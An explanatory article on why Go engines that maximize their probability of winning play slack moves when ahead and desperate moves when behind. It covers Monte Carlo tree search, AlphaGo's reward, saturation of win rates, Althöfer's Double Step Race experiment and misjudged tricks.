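# Why game-playing AI that maximizes its chance of winning plays slack and desperate moves

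## What does a Go engine maximize, and why wins rather than points?

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,000 years ago. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go engine is a computer program that plays the game. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports this match as the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full-size board without a handicap.

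AlphaGo and most other strong engines of its time chose the move with the highest estimated probability of winning, regardless of the size of the win. Human players soon noticed that these engines gave points away for no visible reason when comfortably ahead, and tried moves that could work only if the opponent blundered when behind. Both habits follow from maximizing the probability of winning rather than the number of points.

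### Scoring, komi and handicap stones

The standard board has 19 by 19 intersections, though much early computer work used a 9 by 9 board, where games are shorter. Black moves first. Stones stay where the players put them unless the opponent captures a connected block by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass.

Most Go programs use a form of Chinese scoring, which gives each player one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection those stones surround. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) gives the example of a finished game on a 7 by 7 board, where Black has 21 points and White has 28. White also receives a bonus of 5.5 points, so White wins 33.5 to 21, a margin of 12.5. Other rule sets count differently, for instance territory plus captured stones, but the major rule sets almost always produce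 the same result, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012).

White receives bonus points, called komi, to compensate for Black's advantage of moving first. On the full board, komi is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point rules out most draws and makes half a point the smallest possible winning margin, which occurs fairly often. Bouzy's *MCTS for Computer Go* gives the example of a 9 by 9 game in which Black finishes with 44 points and White with 37. A komi of 7.5 raises White's total to 44.5, so White wins by half a point. The score margin is the difference between the two totals, including komi.

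Players of unequal strength can have a fair game if the weaker one takes Black and places several extra stones, called handicap stones, before play begins. The gap between two amateur ranks corresponds to the number of stones needed to even the game, and nine is the most that players regularly use. The stronger player therefore starts far behind and has to catch up.

In a normal tournament, a player who wins by half a point gets the same reward as one who wins by 60.

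### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Traditional chess programs look several moves ahead and then score each position with a formula based on features such as the number of pieces on each side. That approach failed in Go, where a player has about 200 possible moves per turn, against about 37 in chess, and a game lasts around 300 turns, against 57. Worse, nobody could write a good formula for judging a position, because a lead in territory often leaves a player in a weaker strategic position, as Gelly and colleagues explain.

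Monte Carlo methods avoid the formula. The program plays a position out to the end with random or semi-random moves for both sides, then scores the finished board, which is easy to do. Each of these trials, called a playout, gives a clear answer, but a poor one because the moves were poor. The program runs thousands of playouts and averages the results. Rémi Coulom, the French researcher who wrote the engine Crazy Stone, told a workshop in Japan that the error of this average shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts. He estimated that a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts for each move (*Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, 2007).

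Spending the same number of playouts on every move is wasteful. Coulom's slides show three candidate moves with ten playouts each, which win 9, 3 and 4 times. If the program instead steers its 30 playouts toward whatever looks good, the counts might become 14 wins out of 15, 2 out of 6 and 4 out of 9. The best move now has a firmer estimate, and the bad ones have used up less time. A common rule for the steering gives each move the score

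W/N + c × √(log t / N)

where N is the number of playouts the move has had, W is how many of them it won, t is the total over all moves, and c is a constant that the programmer tunes. The next playout goes to the move with the highest score. The left-hand term favors moves that have done well. The right-hand term favors moves that the program has hardly tried. With c set to 1, the three moves in Coulom's example score about 1.41, 1.09 and 1.06, so the next playout goes to the leader again, but its bonus shrinks with each visit and the others eventually get another turn.

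Monte Carlo tree search applies this idea to the replies as well, and to the replies to the replies. It stores a tree of positions in memory and repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree, choosing a promising move at each point for whichever side is to play.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It runs a playout from there to the end of the game.
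4. It goes back up the path it took and updates the average result stored at every position along the way.

When the search ends, the engine usually plays the move it visited most often. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average value because it is less sensitive to outliers.

The search averages the numbers that its playouts return, and the programmer chooses what those numbers measure. If a playout returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average is the fraction of playouts won, which programmers read as the win rate, the estimated probability of winning. If a playout returns the score margin, the same four steps produce an expected margin in points.

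### AlphaGo's reward

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than handwritten rules. A policy network proposed likely moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. DeepMind then improved it through self-play, in which it played earlier versions of itself.

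The reward in that second stage was zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on the reward, so a win by half a point counted as much in training as a win by 50.5 points. AlphaGo's software counted the final score to determine the winner, but training used only the win or loss. The improved policy network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated humans.

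The next component was the value network, which predicts the result of a game from a position. The team trained it on 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game and labeled +1 or −1 according to who won. When they trained it on whole human games instead, hundreds of nearly identical positions carried the same label, so the network memorized results rather than learning to judge positions.

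Training minimized the squared difference between the network's output and the label, so the best output is the average label. If players like AlphaGo win 70% of the time from some position, the ideal output is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Adding 1 and halving converts any output back into a win rate, here 70%. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, a win rate of 10%.

In match play, AlphaGo evaluated each new position in its search tree with both the value network and a fast playout, which again returned only a win or a loss, and averaged the two results. This equal weighting won at least 95% of its games against versions that weighted the two differently. AlphaGo therefore averaged win rates throughout its search and used them to choose its move.

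AlphaGo's successors kept this objective. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Zero as trained to maximize the probability of winning at a fixed komi of 7.5, without any knowledge of the score difference.

### From average score to counted wins

Go programmers had argued for more than a decade about whether a program should maximize wins or points before DeepMind chose wins. For most of the history of computer Go, they had built programs to maximize points.

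Before Monte Carlo methods became standard, programs estimated territory and chose the move that led to the most of it. Keh-Hsun Chen, who wrote the program Go Intellect, came to think this was a mistake. In *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, Chen (2004) pointed out that maximizing territory would make sense in a gambling match at a dollar a point, but that in a tournament only winning counts. His example was a game that Go Intellect lost. Playing Black, it was about 20 points ahead and had one group in danger. Saving the group would have made a win almost certain, but the program chose a move that seemed to gain more territory within the few moves it could look ahead, and the group died.

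Chen then tried a formula for the chance of winning instead. After 100 moves, if every group was safe, he divided the lead in points by the number of points on the board where boundaries were still unfinished, and converted the ratio into a probability. A 20-point lead with 40 such points gave a 75% chance of winning. This version did fine when no groups were fighting for survival, but played slightly worse than the territory version when some were, because the program could not estimate well who would win those fights. It worked better to keep the territory estimate and adjust it by the estimated chance of winning, for example by adding 10 points when that chance exceeded 99%. This improved the program.

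Chen's difficulty was that he had to write the estimate by hand. Playouts supply one almost for free, since each of them ends in a win or a loss. Even so, the first Monte Carlo programs did not use it that way. Bouzy and Helmstetter, whose paper appeared in 2003, rated a position by the mean score of the random games that started from it. Crazy Stone began the same way. In the 2006 paper that introduced its tree search, Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, stated that "the value of a simulation is the score of the game." (Morandin and colleagues list this paper among those that established the win-or-loss reward, which is not what it describes.)

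The change to counting wins came within months. MoGo, a program by Yizao Wang and Sylvain Gelly, topped the 9 by 9 ranking on a server for Go programs from August 2006. It scored each playout 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Wang and Gelly justify this in one sentence of *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* (2007), calling the 0/1 score "much more robust" than the territory score. By November 2007 Crazy Stone had switched too, and Coulom advised the audience in his slides to pick the move with the best winning rate.

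The papers on the two programs give no figure for how much strength the change added. Wang and Gelly measured the effect of several other features, such as better playout moves, but not of this one, and Coulom's 2007 slides don't mention its effect on strength.

Crazy Stone and MoGo both played GNU Go 3.6 on the 9 by 9 board with a komi of 7.5, but their results don't establish whether counting wins works better than averaging scores. Crazy Stone, which averaged scores, won 25% of its games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. MoGo in its simplest form, which counted wins, won 26% with 5 seconds per move, about 42% with 20 seconds and about 52% with 60. In the log of a 100-game match between Crazy Stone and GNU Go, *Crazy Stone:0003-11* (2006), games averaged 81.5 moves, or about 41 for each side, so 16 minutes per game is roughly 23 seconds per move. At similar speeds,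 then, Crazy Stone won 36% and MoGo about 42%. Crazy Stone's figure comes from only 100 games, so chance alone could produce that gap. The two programs also used different rules to guide their searches and may have run on different hardware.

MoGo's big jump came from giving its playouts more sensible local moves rather than from counting wins. That change raised its success rate against the same opponent from 41% to 80%. In the years after tree search arrived, the strongest Go programs went from 6 kyu, a middling amateur rank, to 4 dan, a strong one. Search, better playouts and faster computers all contributed, so we can't tell from this rise whether counting wins helped. In 2007, the case for counting wins rested on programmers' experience and on an argument.

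### How a rare huge win distorts an average

Suppose Black has two candidate moves on a 9 by 9 board with a komi of 7.5, and the program has run ten playouts for each.

| | Solid move | Wild move |
|---|---|---|
| Nine playouts end in | a win by 1.5 | a loss by 2.5 |
| One playout ends in | a loss by 0.5 | a win by 61.5 |
| Average margin | +1.3 points | +3.9 points |
| Win rate | 90% | 10% |

A program that maximizes its average margin chooses the wild move, even though that move loses nine times out of ten, because one enormous win outweighs nine narrow losses. With these margins, the wild move has the better average whenever it wins more than about 6% of the time. A program that maximizes its chance of winning chooses the solid move. Morandin and colleagues give the same reason for keeping margins out of the reward in AlphaGo-style programs. If margins counted, a small chance of a huge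 win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, and the engine would play worse.

If each point were worth a dollar, the wild move would be correct, provided the playouts were right about how often it works, which is a big assumption. A win by 61.5 points on a board of 81 means that Black has captured nearly everything. In a playout, this typically happens because White, moving more or less at random, failed to rescue a large group that a real opponent would rescue. The search eventually finds White's rescuing move and visits it more and more, but the stored value is an average over everything tried so far, including the playouts in which White went wrong. Coulom measured a bias of this kind in Crazy Stone, and it was large for a game that half a point can decide. After 512 simulations, plain averaging undervalued a position by 5.8 points, on average, for the player about to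 move, because it included replies which that player would never choose.

Averaged margins are also noisier, which is probably a large part of what Wang and Gelly meant by "robust." In the example, the two moves' win rates differ by 80 percentage points, and after ten playouts each rate has a typical error of about 9, so the program can already tell the moves apart. The average margins differ by only 2.6 points, while the wild move's average has a typical error of about 6. The program would need about 370 playouts to reduce that error to one point. The same noise appears in Coulom's measurements of how much Crazy Stone's score estimate changed when he doubled the number of simulations. Even with his best averaging method, doubling from 128 simulations typically changed the estimate by 5.3 points, and doubling from 4,096 still changed it by about 2.

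Counting only wins discards useful information, though. A playout won by 30 points is a better sign than one won by half a point, because a 30-point lead can survive a few mistakes, but the program records both as 1. Chen's compromise had already suggested that combining wins and points might work better than using either alone. On the Go programmers' mailing list, Ben Shoemaker wrote that counting wins seemed to be the strongest strategy so far, but that there was no proof that a combination would always be weaker. The engine KataGo later used such a combination.

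### Two complaints

As engines that maximize their chance of winning became the norm, people who played against them or watched their games began to complain about their play. One complaint was about how the engines played when ahead, and the other was about how they played when behind.

A slack move gives away points while the engine still expects to win. The engine might fill in its own territory, or answer a threat more cautiously than necessary, when a better move was obvious.

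A desperate move is a move by a losing engine that works only if the opponent errs and otherwise makes the loss larger. A typical example is an invasion of an area where the opponent has an obvious answer.

Coulom knew about both by 2007. The games he showed at the workshop included one under the heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot" and two that illustrated what he called speculative attacks. In one of those two, Crazy Stone was trying to provoke a blunder from Go Intellect, Chen's program. Players on Go forums described the programs the same way. In *Playing computers finally good for your game?*, quantumf agreed with another member, who wrote that these programs play safe when they are ahead and, when they are too far behind, have to "play crazy and hope the opponent screws up."

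## Why does maximizing the chance of winning lead to slack and desperate moves?

Slack and desperate moves have four causes, which people who complain about engines tend to confuse. The engine's win rate may differ so little between moves that the engine can't tell good moves from bad ones. The engine may correctly give up points to play safer when it is ahead and to take more risk when it is behind. It may overrate a trick because its search misses the opponent's best reply. Finally, it may have had little training on positions where the game is decided.

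### Saturation

Suppose that, from some position, the final score margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the engine's expected lead in points, and s measures how far the result is likely to stray from it. The engine wins if the margin ends up above zero, so

win rate = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its center. Real margins don't follow this curve exactly, but it is a workable simplification. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses it inside KataGo, whose neural network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the final score.

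With s = 10, the value of one extra point depends heavily on the size of the lead:

| Expected lead | Win rate | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50.0% | 4.0 percentage points |
| 10 points | 84.1% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 20 points | 97.7% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 30 points | 99.87% | 0.04 percentage points |

An extra point therefore raises the win rate about a hundred times less when an engine is 30 points ahead than when the game is even. This flattening of the win rate near 0 or 1 is called saturation. Likewise, an engine 30 points behind has a win rate of 0.13%, and giving up another point lowers that by only 0.04 percentage points.

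Differences this small are hard to distinguish from noise in the search. If one move is worth a point more than another, an engine in an even game needs about 1,300 playouts for each move before the gap between their win rates reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. At 30 points ahead, it needs about 63,000. A value network doesn't solve the problem, because its predictions contain errors too. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters in an even game, but at 30 points ahead it outweighs a three-point difference on the board.

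Petr Baudiš, who wrote the Go program Pachi, explained in *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011) that when a game is almost won, a move that extends the lead has only a slightly higher win rate than a move that does essentially nothing. He called this a low signal-to-noise ratio. Althöfer (2012) endorsed his account as a concise description of the basic problem.

The argument doesn't depend on the bell curve. In a 2019 paper on 9 by 9 Go, Morandin and colleagues use a different S-shaped curve for their engine SAI:

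win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

Here the lead includes komi, and β sets how steeply the win rate rises with the lead. At a win rate of p, one more point raises the win rate by roughly β × p × (1 − p). This gain is about 1/25 as large at a 99% win rate as in an even game, and about 1/250 as large at 99.9%. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the signal used to correct the network shrinks to almost nothing.

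Saturation also explains why engines so often win by very small margins. As the players settle the boundaries, less remains uncertain and s shrinks, so even a small lead becomes nearly safe. Suppose an engine leads by 2.5 points late in the game and s has fallen to 0.5. Its win rate is practically 100%. If it gives up a point, its win rate is still 99.87%, but if it gives up another, its lead falls to 0.5 and its win rate drops to 84%. Because losing the second point lowers the win rate much more, the engine tends to stop giving points away before it loses the lead. Once nothing remains uncertain, a half-point lead gives the same win rate as any larger lead.

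Making an engine stronger doesn't solve this problem. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a 2018 forum thread that Spight started, a member called mitsun pointed out that for an infinitely strong network every move would have a win rate of exactly 1 or 0. Such an engine would have no basis for choosing between two winning moves.

### Althöfer's Double Step Race

In *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations* (2008), Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician at Jena University in Germany, tested this effect in a game he made as simple as possible, the Double Step Race. Black and White each have one stone at the left end of their own lane. Black moves first. On each turn, a player moves their stone one or two squares to the right, and whoever reaches the end of their lane first wins. The stones can't block or capture each other. In a race labeled 6-vs-5, Black has six squares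 to cover and White has five.

The best strategy is to move two squares every time, though if the remaining distance is odd, a single step does no harm. Black needs three turns to cover six squares, so with best play Black wins if White has at least five squares left and loses otherwise.

In the experiment, both players ran n random playouts for each legal move, without a search tree, and chose the move with the better results. Althöfer ran 10,000 games for each combination of eight races and seven values of n, or 560,000 games in total. Black always had six squares to cover, and the columns show how many White had. Black won this many of each 10,000:

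| n | 3 squares | 4 squares | 5 squares | 6 squares | 7 squares | 8 squares | 9 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | 2,204 | 4,805 | 6,933 | 9,340 | 9,649 | 9,967 | 9,988 |
| 2 | 193 | 1,987 | 5,799 | 6,970 | 9,654 | 9,752 | 9,991 | 9,996 |
| 4 | 47 | 1,468 | 7,039 | 7,450 | 9,905 | 9,868 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 8 | 2 | 836 | 8,573 | 8,228 | 9,989 | 9,969 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
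| 16 | 0 | 286 | 9,557 | 9,264 | 10,000 | 9,992 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 32 | 0 | 40 | 9,936 | 9,875 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 9,991 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Althöfer also counted the games in which Black's first move was a single step, which he called a lazy move:

| n | 3 squares | 4 squares | 5 squares | 6 squares | 7 squares | 8 squares | 9 squares | 10 squares |
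|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,714 | 3,992 | 3,511 | 3,732 | 4,259 | 4,798 | 4,935 | 4,954 |
| 2 | 4,363 | 3,270 | 2,797 | 2,993 | 3,625 | 4,493 | 4,803 | 4,955 |
| 4 | 3,864 | 2,368 | 2,091 | 2,081 | 2,870 | 3,988 | 4,755 | 4,897 |
| 8 | 2,968 | 1,319 | 1,131 | 1,281 | 1,835 | 3,331 | 4,502 | 4,920 |
| 16 | 1,775 | 568 | 396 | 465 | 831 | 2,399 | 4,185 | 4,912 |
| 32 | 642 | 118 | 64 | 86 | 250 | 1,334 | 3,395 | 4,687 |
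| 64 | 80 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 32 | 438 | 2,339 | 4,453 |

With 16 playouts per move, Black started lazily in 396 games of the tight 6-vs-5 race and in 4,912 games of the easy 6-vs-10 race. In the 6-vs-3 race, which Black loses with best play, it started lazily in 1,775 games. In every row, lazy moves are rarest in the 6-vs-5 or the 6-vs-6 race, where the result is closest.

Althöfer's explanation is saturation. In a lopsided race, all moves score near 1 or near 0, so a worse move is more likely to come out on top by chance. The game is small enough to check this by working out how often a random playout wins after each first move:

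| Race | After a double step | After a single step |
|---|---|---|
| 6-vs-3 | 6.25% | 0% |
| 6-vs-5 | 57.0% | 27.7% |
| 6-vs-10 | 100% | 99.8% |

In the 6-vs-10 race, a playout that starts with a single step loses only if Black then takes only single steps and White takes only double steps. That has a 1 in 512 chance of happening, so with 16 playouts per move, both moves usually win all 16. The method breaks ties with a fair coin flip (Althöfer, 2010, *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*), so Black played the lazy single step almost half the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly 1,200 playouts per move.

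The same thing happens in the 6-vs-3 race, where Black will probably lose. Black can win only by taking three double steps while White takes three single steps. After Black's initial double step, one playout in 16 follows this sequence. The chance that none of 16 playouts does is 36%, and in those cases both moves have zero wins and the program picks between them with equal probability. It should therefore choose the lazy move in 17.8% of games, almost exactly the 1,775 in 10,000 that Althöfer counted.

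The harm these lazy moves did varied by race. In the 6-vs-10 race they were harmless, since Black still won all 10,000 games. In the 6-vs-3 race, each one gave up Black's only remaining chance, though White rarely made the errors that Black needed. In the 6-vs-5 and 6-vs-6 races, a lazy first move turned a won position into a lost one. Althöfer also links the laziness to a result with 16 playouts, where Black won more games in the 6-vs-5 race (9,557) than in the 6-vs-6 race (9,264), even though White started closer to the goal in the 6-vs-5 race.

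The experiment shows that saturation and noise are enough to produce wasted moves on both sides of a lopsided game. The other three causes can't be responsible here, because a single step is never safer than a double step, there are no tricks to overlook, and the program isn't trained. Random playouts also rank the moves correctly, and Althöfer notes that in these races the program's choice approaches the best move as the number of playouts grows.

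The same simplicity limits what we can learn about Go from the race. The race has no score margin, so a lazy move wastes distance rather than points. It has no equivalent of a hopeless invasion, because the players never interact. Go engines also run far more than 64 playouts and use a search tree to concentrate them on promising moves. We therefore can't use the lazy-move counts to estimate how often a Go engine plays slack moves, or how many games it loses because of them.

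### Safety when ahead, risk when behind

An engine can also have a good reason to give up points. In the formula Φ(m/s), the win rate depends on the expected margin, m, divided by its standard deviation, s. An engine that is ahead can raise this ratio by increasing its lead or by making the result less uncertain. When an engine is behind, m is negative, so taking risks raises its win rate by increasing s and bringing the ratio closer to zero.

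| Situation | Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | +4 points | 4 | 84% |
| Ahead | Ambitious | +8 points | 12 | 75% |
| Behind | Patient | −5 points | 5 | 16% |
| Behind | Gamble | −12 points | 15 | 21% |

An engine that maximizes its win rate plays the safe move when ahead and the gamble when behind. An engine that maximizes its expected score makes the opposite choice in both cases. Anyone who judges the moves by points will think the first engine wasted 4 points when ahead and 7 when behind.

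The first engine would still choose the safe move if that move's expected margin were only 3 points, and the gamble if its expected loss were 14, because each would still have the higher win rate. The gamble loses by more than 20 points about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the patient move. Coulom's heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot" describes how such an engine would play.

Strong human players have similar preferences. Wu notes that in many strategy games they favor simple options when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing. Baudiš describes how this works in Go. A strong player with a large advantage closes off the remaining openings for attack, avoids sequences with an unclear result, and then extends the lead if possible. One who is behind in an even game tries to set up hard-to-read complications.

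Baudiš writes that a Monte Carlo program with a large lead plays moves that hardly affect the safety of its stones, and carelessly enters sequences where a mistake would be dangerous. An engine trading points for safety would do the opposite. This suggests that saturation, rather than a preference for safety, caused many of the moves older programs played when ahead, although Baudiš does not count them.

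Morandin and colleagues tested versions of the engine SAI that calculate as if their lead were smaller than it is, which makes them try for more points. They ran 400 games at each setting. When networks of equal strength played each other, the score-seeking versions won noticeably fewer games, but White's average winning margin, normally about 10 points, rose by as much as 7.6 points. Aiming for a bigger win therefore does reduce the chance of winning between equals. Part of the drop in wins may instead come from these versions overestimating their chances when they are behind, which Morandin and colleagues expected to hurt their play.

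Against a much weaker network, however, White's average margin rose by as much as 23.7 points, from 7.5, with only a very small loss of playing strength. The ordinary version of SAI had been giving up more than 20 points on a board with 81 intersections for almost no extra safety. Most of its slack play against a weak opponent therefore came from giving no weight to the score.

### Tricks that the search misjudges

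A gamble makes sense only if the engine correctly estimates its chance of success, but many desperate moves fail against an obvious reply. Baudiš explains that a losing Monte Carlo program looks for the move with the highest win rate. Ideally, that move would be a sophisticated trap, but more often it is the one that the playouts "mis-evaluate the most."

This happens because the engine picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, and saturation makes errors in those estimates matter more. Suppose a losing engine has a sound move that wins 3% of the time and a trick that wins 1% of the time, but the playouts overestimate the trick's chance by 4 percentage points. The trick appears to win 5% of the time, so the engine plays it. In an even game, the sound move might win 50% of the time and the trick 40%. The same error would raise the trick's estimate to only 44%, and the engine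 would play the sound move.

Like the wild move in the earlier example, such errors arise because the opponent misses obvious replies in playouts, and because the average still includes bad replies after the search has found the right one. In *Wishful Thinking*, a post on the blog of the Go program SmartGo, Anders Kierulf (2016) used averaging to explain the pointless threats AlphaGo made after falling behind in its fourth game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. A threat is a move that will gain something large unless the opponent answers it. Kierulf points out that the search finds the correct answer but also spends some of its time on replies that ignore the threat. Those replies raise the move's average.

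For example, suppose an engine has a win rate of 10%. It considers a threat that reduces its win rate to 9% if the opponent answers, because the exchange loses a point, and raises it to 80% if the opponent ignores it. If 3% of the search goes to replies that ignore the threat, the average is

0.97 × 9% + 0.03 × 80% = 11.1%

The threat now looks better than not playing it, though its real value against a competent opponent is 9%. As the search continues, it spends a smaller share of its time on the bad replies, and the error disappears once that share falls below about 1.4%. But the engine has many possible threats, and each needs its own search. Kierulf recommended treating the opponent's answer as a yes-or-no decision and using the value of the best reply instead of an average. His account plausibly explains AlphaGo's moves, but he did not test it on AlphaGo's search.

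Baier and Winands (2018), in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, identify the same weakness across several games. They attribute the poor tactical play of Monte Carlo tree search partly to averaging and partly to examining only a few promising lines closely. Both make the search more likely to miss a short sequence that refutes a move.

A losing engine may also play moves that postpone bad news. Programmers call this the horizon effect, because the search pushes a problem beyond the point where it can detect it. Baudiš describes how it arises in Pachi:

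1. The playouts misjudge a local fight, for example by treating an enemy group as dead when it can survive.
2. In one branch, the search looks far enough ahead to find the move that saves the group, and the win rate of that branch falls.
3. Another branch starts with an unrelated move elsewhere. The search hasn't yet found the saving move there, so the win rate is still too high.
4. The engine switches to the unrelated move, and the search has to find the saving move again.

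Baudiš illustrates this with a game Pachi played online in June 2011. Pachi had Black, and in its playouts White usually made a bad move that killed White's own group. Whenever the search found White's better move, it switched to a different move for Black and had to find the reply again. In Baudiš's experience, most losses by programs of this kind began with a playout error that the search then pushed over the horizon.

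More computing power helps less than one might expect. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller (2013) tested programs on types of positions that playouts tend to misjudge. A few of the best programs could handle most of these types within the playouts, but they were hard to solve by searching the whole board.

Neural networks changed the opponent that the win rate assumes. In the thread that Spight started, a member called dfan explained that a win rate from playouts describes games between two bad players. It tends to be too close to 50%, since the leader might give away a whole group at any moment. The value network of AlphaGo Zero aims to predict something else, namely how often the engine would beat itself from the same position. (The network only approximates this, and Spight doubted that anyone had tested how closely.)

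Each assumption can mislead an engine that is losing to a human. Playouts treat the opponent as too weak, so refutable tricks look promising. Self-play treats the opponent as equal to the engine, so a move that would trouble a human may look as hopeless as any other. Win rates are then close to zero for every move, and this saturation makes the moves hard to tell apart. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui averaged a value network's estimates with playout results, so it was exposed to both problems.

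### Little training on decided positions

An engine that learns from self-play learns most about the positions it reaches often. Positions in which one side is hopelessly behind are less common when the losing side resigns. Morandin and colleagues report that SAI resigns when its win rate falls below a set threshold, and that most of its self-play games end this way. According to Wu, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo (Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go) also resigned during training, whereas KataGo plays its games to the end.

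Resignation saves computing time, since further play would rarely change the winner. DeepMind disabled it in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games to check how often the engine resigned games it could have won. The network therefore trained on some hopeless positions, but far fewer than if every game had continued.

The gap matters when the engine's opponent plays on, or when the engine starts a game with a large handicap. Its value network then has to evaluate positions unlike most of those in its training, and its policy network has to suggest moves for them. Either network may do this badly.

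There is good evidence that engines play badly in such positions, but less evidence that resignation is the cause. *Updates and a New Run* (2019), a post about KataGo on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed it, says that AlphaZero-style engines "lose any idea of how to play" when every move seems almost certain to lose. The post attributes this to the lack of a second signal such as the score. This is the saturation problem, which would remain even if these engines never resigned.

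The extra examples from playing every game to the end would teach the engine little, because nearly every position after the decisive moment would carry the same label, whether the moves that followed were good or bad. The policy network learns by imitating the search, and it gains little from a search that has no basis for preferring one move to another. Wu says that KataGo still learns something from continued play because it also tries to improve its score.

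Older programs are another reason to treat resignation as a secondary cause. Crazy Stone was already playing slack and desperate moves in 2007, when its playouts ran to the end of the game and it had no value network trained by self-play. Having little training on decided positions may make newer engines play them worse, but it can't have started the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much it adds. Wu trained several versions of KataGo, each with one feature removed, but none of them restored resignation.

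### Which of these are errors?

Whether a move is an error depends on the goal. An engine that receives the same reward for every win is right to give up points for safety when ahead and to take a real gamble when behind. A player who wants a close score or an instructive game may dislike the result, but a stronger engine with the same reward would play the same way in those circumstances.

Overrating a trick is an error even when the only goal is to maximize the chance of winning, because the move lowers that chance unless the actual opponent is likely to miss the trick. A strong player who has given a beginner nine handicap stones can reasonably try moves that would fail against an equal. To do the same, the engine would need an estimate of how this particular opponent plays, which neither playouts nor self-play provides. Bad evaluations caused by too little training are also errors by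 this standard.

If two moves are both certain to win, the reward gives the engine no reason to prefer the one that wins by more, and it can safely choose by coin flip. But if the moves only look equal because the estimates are too coarse, a coin flip can lose the game. Althöfer's 2010 paper gives an example in which a player can win immediately or move to a position where the opponent has n possible replies, one of which wins for the opponent while all the others lose. With k playouts per move, the program fails to notice the danger with probability (1 − 1/n)^k, and then chooses by coin flip. If the opponent has 200 replies, about as many as in a typical Go position, and the program runs 100 playouts per move, it gives up the certain win about 30% of the time, and a competent opponent would then beat it.

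More search would reduce this kind of damage and expose more of the false tricks, but the engine would still choose moves without regard to points. With unlimited search, it would evaluate every position as a certain win or a certain loss. It would never turn a win into a loss, but it could still choose a move that wins by half a point over one that wins by 50. In a lost position, nothing in its objective would favor stubborn resistance over a pointless threat.

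## What did observers see in the games of these programs?

Moves with different causes can look the same on the board. An engine may lose a point because of saturation or because it sensibly traded the point for safety, and a failed invasion may be a fair gamble or a trick that the search overrated. The best way to tell these causes apart is to know the engine's win rate when it chose the move. Observers seldom had these win rates, though DeepMind published some for AlphaGo.

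### Crazy Stone in 2007

Coulom, the engine's programmer, was the first to observe its games in detail. In a 2007 talk, he illustrated "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot" with a game against an opponent listed as Jimmy. He also showed speculative attacks on Go Intellect and on a human listed as Miel. Other slides showed a "crazy" opening against MoGo, play in the center against GNU Go, and an "ugly blunder" against a human.

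Saturation and deliberate changes in risk would both produce the pattern described in the heading about margins, so the heading doesn't show which was responsible. The speculative attacks are harder to classify. Crazy Stone was then ranked 2 kyu on the Go server KGS, just below the dan ranks of strong amateurs, and Coulom considered it stronger than traditional programs on the full board. Opponents at that level do blunder, so some of the attacks may have been reasonable gambles. But playouts also tend to overrate such attacks, and the slides don't include the win rates needed to distinguish between these explanations.

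### AlphaGo's first games against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won by four games to one. Each player had two hours plus overtime, and White received a komi of 7.5, as Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, announced before the match. (Demis Hassabis is DeepMind's chief executive.)

The first complaint about slack play concerned move 80 of game 1, which AlphaGo won as White. The professional An Younggil called the move "slack." Kierulf (2016), in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that area. If so, the move traded points for safety. Kierulf said he would love to know how AlphaGo evaluated the move, but without that information his suggestion remains a guess. In his post, Hassabis describes the players as neck-and-neck for the whole game. If AlphaGo's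 win rate was also close to even, saturation can't explain the move.

AlphaGo could become a clear favorite early in a game. In game 3, the win rates DeepMind released were 59% at move 28, 72% at move 48 and 84% at move 84, according to the course notes in the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*. Lee resigned after move 176. In the bell-curve example with a standard deviation of 10 points, one more point still adds 2.3 percentage points at a win rate of 84%. AlphaGo therefore still had a good reason to play for points at move 84, and saturation would matter mainly later.

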